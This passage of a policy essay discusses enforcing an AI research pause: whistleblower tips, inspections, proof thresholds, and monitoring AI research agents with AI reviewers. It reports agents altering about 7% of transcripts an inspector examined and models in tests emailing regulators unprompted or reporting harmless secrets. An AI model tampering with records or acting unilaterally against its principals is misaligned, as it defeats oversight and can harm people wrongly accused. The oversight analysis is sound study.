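The article also provides for "incentives" but doesn't set a payment. It protects only people whose information is credible, which is a problem because an employee can't know in advance whether the agency will believe her. She would have more certainty under California's test, which is whether she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

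### From a tip to evidence

An office receiving reports about a pause would have to sort them quickly, and could give priority to those that are specific, can be checked, and come from someone in a position to know. A claim as vague as "My company is cheating" might be true, but an investigator would not know where to start. A report naming a computing job, a building and a date can be checked within hours. Language models make it easy to write thousands of plausible false reports, so details that only an insider could know would count for more than fluent writing.

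Investigators should secure the evidence before the company learns of the investigation. The False Claims Act is a useful precedent, because courts keep new whistleblower lawsuits secret while the Justice Department investigates. During a pause, officials could quietly ask a cloud provider for its logs or a power company for its meter readings. They would order the AI company to preserve its records later, ideally when investigators were already on site.

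Investigators would interview the whole team on the same day, so that nobody had time to agree on a story. A judge could authorise searches of offices, homes and computers. For searches in another country, Scher suggests using an international judge accepted by the host country. This would make it harder for that country's officials to warn the target, or for foreign officials to abuse the power to search.

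### The inspection that no country has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains the strongest existing power to search another country's sites. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, and the accused country can't refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and must let the team inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival. The country can cover up sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with the accusation.

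No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although members have repeatedly accused each other of breaking it. The reasons are probably political. A government that demanded an inspection might have to reveal how its spies had found the site. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the weapons had already been moved, the accused country would look innocent and its accuser foolish. The accused country could also respond by demanding an inspection of one of its accuser's most sensitive sites. Governments have preferred quieter methods, such as asking for clarification. In Syria, the convention's inspectors investigated chemical attacks through special missions.

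*Article X* includes a faster version for AI. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the executive council changed the limit. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, who would come from lists prepared in advance.

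These searches at the gate would have worked well for missiles, but a team can send a model's weights out over a network cable. It can also erase its experiment records in minutes, so 24 hours is long enough to destroy most of the evidence. Inspectors would depend heavily on records held elsewhere and on what the whistleblower had told them to look for.

The draft treaty would also make inspections harder to start, because a majority of the council would have to vote for them. But the council could act on the agency's own analysis, so no government would have to make the accusation itself. Governments could also agree that every major AI country would be inspected, say, five times a year, whether or not anyone suspected it. A visit prompted by a tip would then look much like the others, and the country would have less reason to take offence or search for an informant.

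### Would a lie detector help?

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency use it on all their personnel, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that it is reliable for screening. The best-known review, published by the US National Research Council in 2003, found that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific event much better than chance but far from perfectly. Screening that isn't about a specific event is less accurate. People can also learn to fool the test.

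The review's example has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. A setting that flagged only about 40 innocent people would miss eight of the ten spies. Testing every AI researcher during a pause would similarly flag many innocent people.

Scher thinks even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. This is reasonable if officials already have a tip and ask about one particular project, but a failed test should never be enough to stop work or accuse anyone. Interviewing each team member separately would usually reveal more, because their answers contain facts investigators can check.

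### How much proof before work stops?

Stopping one computing job for a few days does much less harm than closing a laboratory, so it should need less proof. Let p be the probability that the work is forbidden, H the harm of letting forbidden work continue, and C the cost of stopping lawful work. Stopping is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words when

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose halting one lawful job for a week would cost $1 million, and the government values the harm from another week of forbidden research at $9 million. It should halt a suspected job if it is more than 10% sure the job is forbidden. Wrongly closing the whole laboratory for six months might cost $300 million. If a justified closure would prevent $100 million of harm, the government would need to be more than 75% sure. Nobody can measure the harm precisely, so these figures only illustrate why the government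 should require stronger proof when a mistake would cost more.

The usual legal standards could be arranged in the same order.

| What investigators have | What the authority could do |
|---|---|
| A specific report that they can check | Preserve records and make quiet enquiries |
| Good reason to suspect a violation, supported by a second kind of evidence | Search, and stop the suspect job for up to a week |
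| Evidence that a violation is more likely than not | Suspend the project for longer and fine the company |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Convict individuals of a crime |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders partly follow this pattern, since longer orders need firmer grounds. But unless the danger were too imminent to wait, the Secretary of Commerce would first have to notify the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. That is fair to a company with an unsafe model, but it would warn people running a covert project. Under a pause, the authority should secure the records before giving notice.

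Some people under investigation will be innocent, so the authority should keep the names of everyone it investigates secret until it reaches a finding. It should tell them what they are accused of once the evidence is safe, and let them appeal to someone who did not run the investigation. If a halted computing job turns out to be lawful, the government should pay for the lost computing time. Employers should not be able to fire someone merely because investigators interviewed them.

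Anyone who knowingly invents a violation should face a penalty, but an honest mistake should not be punished, because few employees can be sure that a project is illegal. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, but it barred only five people in fiscal 2025.

### One tip from start to finish

Suppose a research pause has been law for 38 days. An engineer in San Francisco notices that a project called "data quality" is still training models on 512 chips. Without copying any files, she talks to a lawyer, who sends the authority an anonymous report with the project's name, the dates and the location of its records.

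The next morning, an official who used to train models reads the report and marks it urgent, because data cleaning should not need 512 chips for weeks. He asks her through the lawyer how many people could know these details. She says about 30, so a discreet check is unlikely to identify her.

The company has a resident inspector, who already holds a copy of its computing logs. The official asks her for the records of 12 projects, without saying which one matters or why. By evening she finds that the "data quality" job has been saving new model weights every few hours since the pause began. Without a resident, the authority would have had to either ask the company and risk warning it, or infer this from electricity readings and a cloud provider's records, which might have taken two weeks.

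On the third day, a judge approves a search and a seven-day halt to that one job, while the rest of the company keeps working. The inspector is already in the building when the order arrives, so she can secure the team's files within minutes. A visiting team would have had to travel and get past reception, giving someone inside time to delete the records.

Investigators interview five members of the project separately that afternoon. Four say they were cleaning data for the company's chatbot. The fifth says they were comparing two training methods and that their manager had told them the lawyers had approved it. The manager produces an approval, but it covers a much smaller experiment that ended before the pause.

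Two outside specialists who have not seen the tip then test the newer method on a small model. It reaches the same score as the old method with 20% less computing, an improvement that the pause's rules plainly forbid. On the ninth day the authority finds that the company broke the law. It clears a junior engineer whose name was on the job, because his messages show that he asked whether the work was allowed and got a false answer.

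The company appeals and loses. It pays $2 million for each of the 40 days the job ran after the pause began, or $80 million. Under a reward programme like the SEC's, the engineer would be due between $8 million and $24 million, and she could withhold her name from the authority until she claimed the reward.

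## Do these methods still work when AI agents do most of the research?

Inspectors and whistleblowers can expose secret research partly because the people doing it talk to colleagues, change jobs and have to answer questions. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but people still chose the projects and corrected the agents, so both methods would probably still have worked. If agents could do the research alone, a covert project might need only a handful of people, and inspectors would rely much more on records.

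### How much research agents do now

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI estimated the share of staff-assigned research tasks that its agents complete without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

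Before June, the total running time of OpenAI's agents was less than its staff's working time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for each day of human work. In October they averaged 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day. Running time doesn't measure quality, and OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

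Using a different measure, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured, according to a Chinese article on the same figures (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*).

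METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check METR's reasoning, and a pause inspector would need to see the full evidence.

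Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what this means for researchers' work. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Since algorithms are only one source of progress, she reasons that doubling overall progress through software alone would require them to improve two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour, L, and computing for experiments, C, matter equally in finding better algorithms:

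progress in algorithms ∝ √(L × C)

If computing power grows only at its usual rate, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's best guess is that AI now multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it would change if computing mattered more than labour. But even a fivefold gain would greatly reduce the number of people a covert project needs.

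### Fewer people who could talk

If each person has a 1% chance of talking in a year, the leak formula gives a 200-person project about an 87% chance of exposure within the year and a 10-person project about 10%. The chance falls slowly at first as a project shrinks. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. A 200-person project that cut its staff by 40% would still have 120 people and a 70% chance of exposure. The chance drops below 50% only when fewer than about 70 people know.

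Faster work lowers the chance of exposure just as a smaller team does, because the formula multiplies people by time. If 200 people finish a year's work in five weeks, their chance of exposure is about 18%, the same as for 20 people working the whole year. Experiments that need weeks of computing would limit how far a project could shorten its schedule.

A leader who needs only ten people can also select them more carefully for loyalty. If each has a 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, the project has about a 1% chance of being exposed that year.

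Agents may also reduce what colleagues outside the team hear about its work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, because agents are good at fixing technical problems. During a pause, a researcher who asked for help with a stubborn training run might have made a colleague wonder why anyone was training a model, whereas an agent would help without wondering.

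Inspectors would find it easier to monitor the staff of smaller companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which people still control the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. A few inspectors could not interview 10,000 employees in a week, but they could interview 100, and they would soon notice if ten of those 100 were often missing.

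### When computing power is enough

Most AI research today needs both experts and computing power. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research, computing power will be enough. A covert project would need unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The chips would run both the experiments and the model that plans them and writes the code. The project could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed, without recruiting anyone whose absence from another job might attract attention.

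Scher doubts that a company's security could keep a well-resourced government from stealing a model's weights. He also warns that small models running on ordinary consumer hardware would be much harder to find than human researchers.

The cost would not stop a government either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, so 20 researchers at that rate would use about $17.5 million a year. In one experiment at Anthropic, agents worked on a research problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The experiment covered a single task with a score to aim for, which much research lacks.

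Scher's argument is sound, but agents in 2026 do not yet meet its condition. OpenAI's agents still fail, or need help, on more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A covert project would therefore still need people who could tell when an agent had misunderstood the problem or was pursuing a bad idea.

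A pause that began now could preserve some of this dependence on people by stopping models from getting better at research. A pause that began after agents could work alone would be too late, because the capable models would already exist. Scher lists some ways to keep future models from becoming that capable, such as limiting computer code to 5% of their training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. Governments could also allow chips to run only approved models. That would require control of nearly every relevant chip, and copy protection on films and music, the closest precedent, has worked poorly.

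### Watching agents instead of people

Automation would make some monitoring at a declared organisation more acceptable because, as Scher points out, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Few people would object if an inspector recorded every command an agent gave, or read everything it wrote while planning an experiment. An inspector could also reload the model with its saved records and question it about the same experiment many times, changing the wording to see whether the answers agreed.

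But this would still raise some privacy problems. An agent's records include the instructions its user typed, and perhaps the user's emails and files. Scher also suggests software that would screen everything going into and out of AI models for forbidden research. If this software covered a company's products as well as its internal research agents, it would screen the public's conversations too. A law could let inspectors read internal agents' records freely but require a specific reason to open a customer's.

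Agents leave far more text than people do. If a company's 3,000 technical staff used agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do, the agents would run for about 684,000 hours in a five-day week. The 28 full-time reviewers estimated earlier for such a company would have 700 hours to review this work, or about one hour for every 1,000 hours the agents ran.

Even the agent decisions that monitors block would be too many for an inspector to examine closely. In August, Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly 700 a day. An inspector who spent five minutes on each would need nearly 60 hours to review one day's blocks. Most of the blocked decisions presumably had nothing to do with the kind of research a pause would forbid, and these monitors might not block anything in a forbidden experiment.

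### AI reviewers and their mistakes

AI would therefore have to do most of the reading, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, where METR called its AI reviewers "often-unreliable". AI reviewers can overlook violations, misunderstand a project's jargon or confidently summarize events that didn't happen. A company could also disguise forbidden work or put misleading explanations in its files.

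METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which one model watched another for signs of a secret extra task. How often it caught the task depended on the two models' relative strength. Inspectors should therefore have a reviewing model at least as capable as the company's best research agent. This might be possible at a declared organisation during a pause, because the law could require the company to provide its strongest permitted model. A company that had secretly trained a stronger one would still have an advantage over the inspectors' model.

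Using the same model as both researcher and reviewer would be risky because it could make the same mistake in both roles or be less likely to report a copy of itself. Inspectors could use models from at least two developers and investigate any differences between their findings.

Inspectors could also measure how well the AI reviewers detect violations by adding invented ones to the records. If inspectors planted 50 and the AI found 40, its detection rate on the planted cases would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. Real violations might be harder to find, since the people responsible would try to hide them. Inspectors should make some of the planted cases difficult and read a random sample of the records that the AI marked as harmless.

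Even a perfect reviewer would make mistakes if the records were wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators never saw some of the agents' activity, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The alterations METR saw were small, but the company had not told the agents to deceive an inspector. The same thing could happen during a pause if agents treated the inspection as an obstacle to their task.

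The logs that inspectors copy should therefore come from a separate system that the agents can't change. If an independent measurement showed that the chips ran for 10,000 hours and the logs covered only 9,000, the inspectors could ask about the missing 1,000 without knowing what research the chips were used for.

### Could a model be the whistleblower?

An AI agent that carries out forbidden research also witnesses it, and in tests some models have reported apparent wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports on the model's safety tests, describes one such case. While working for a simulated drug company, the model found evidence of falsified clinical trials and tried to email US regulators and a news organisation. Anthropic reported that the model often took such bold action when it saw serious wrongdoing, had tools such as email, and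 had been told to take initiative. Anthropic also warned that this behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, published in November 2025. They gave models routine work in various invented situations and included evidence of misconduct in the files. Some model families reported to outsiders far more often than others. Models reported much more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A covert project would probably give its agents complicated tasks and detailed procedures anyway, so its leaders might suppress reports without trying.

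Models can also report conduct that isn't wrong. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models in invented situations, along with a trial on whistleblowing. Some of the imaginary companies in the trial had plainly harmless secrets, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea, and models sometimes tried to report those too. They seem to have responded partly to suspicious details in the story, such as secret documents and guilty executives, rather than to actual harm. Borderline AI research would be harder to judge, and nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately models would report breaches of a research pause.

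There is still a good case for letting an AI agent alert an inspector. The agent has access to the instructions, code and results as they are produced, and it has no salary, shares or family to lose. It could send an inspector the ID number of a suspicious computing job within minutes, while a human employee might spend months deciding whether to speak. This would be especially useful in a project with only a few human members, all of them loyal to it.

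The most obvious drawback would be false accusations. If 30,000 agents each completed ten tasks a day and wrongly reported one task in 10,000, inspectors would receive 30 false reports a day. Checking them at half an hour each would take 15 hours, which is manageable. At one false report per 1,000 tasks, checking would take 150 hours a day, or the work of 30 inspectors who each spent five hours a day on reviews. An innocent researcher might also come under suspicion because an agent misunderstood a joke, and the company's staff would become more careful about what they told their agents.

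The owner's control over the model is a more basic weakness. A company could train its agents not to report, tell them that the authorities had approved the project, or disconnect the reporting channel. Thousands of copies of one model also can't count as thousands of independent witnesses in the leak formula, because if the company has trained one copy to keep quiet, the others will probably keep quiet too. Inspectors could stage violations to see whether the agents reported them, but a model might recognise the test. At an undeclared site, the leaders would use a model without a reporting channel.

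Anthropic's position leaves room for a limited form of whistleblowing by AI agents. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, accepts that telling outsiders about severe misconduct could be right in principle. But it says Claude should basically rule out doing so without authorisation for now, because the model's judgement isn't good enough and society has no arrangements for such reports. A pause law could create those arrangements by requiring declared organisations to give their agents a private channel to the resident inspector and forbidding them to punish or retrain a model for using it.

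An AI agent that reports violations should only be able to send inspectors a short alert that points to the relevant records. It should not be able to contact journalists, copy files or stop the work. Inspectors should check the records after an alert, but never treat the alert alone as sufficient evidence against anyone. With those limits, agent reporting is worth testing at companies that already let evaluators in. It should not replace reports by people, because a company can control an agent's behavior much more easily than a person's.

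### The people who would remain

Even a highly automated company would need people to decide what its agents work on and to pay for the computing. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text its agents produced was planning at that level. In a covert project, some of the people in these roles would know a great deal about the work, while others would see only how much the computing cost.

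| Role | What they would see | Would they know enough to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | The goal, the agents' instructions and the results | Yes, but they would probably be running the project |
| Person who allocates computing | How many chips each project gets, and its stated purpose | Often enough to be suspicious |
| Budget approver | Spending on chips, power and outside services | Only if the spending had no plausible explanation |
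| Engineer who approves agents' changes | Particular pieces of code, and why the agent wants to change them | Sometimes, if they understand training |
| Data-centre operator | Power use, broken equipment and busy machines | Rarely, without training or a list of approved jobs |

The people who allocate computing would be among the most useful witnesses. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. An allocator would notice a similar shift at the start of a pause. They could tell an inspector exactly which projects the chips had been reassigned to, though they might not know whether the new work was legal.

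Data-centre staff could become better witnesses if governments told them what to look for. Suppose ten people run a covert project, each with a 1% yearly chance of talking, and 60 operators keep its computers working. The ten people alone create about a 10% yearly chance of exposure. If the operators understand so little that each has only a 0.1% yearly chance of making a useful report, the total rises to about 15%. If training and a reward raised each operator's chance to 0.5%, the total would be about 33%.

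The training could be simple, because operators can spot warning signs without understanding a new algorithm. They might notice that a building officially serving customers uses just as much power when the customers are asleep, or that a group of machines is missing from the list given to inspectors. Either may have an innocent explanation, so the operator's report should lead to a check of the computing records. At an undeclared site, operators might be the only people outside the core team who could tell the authorities that it exists.
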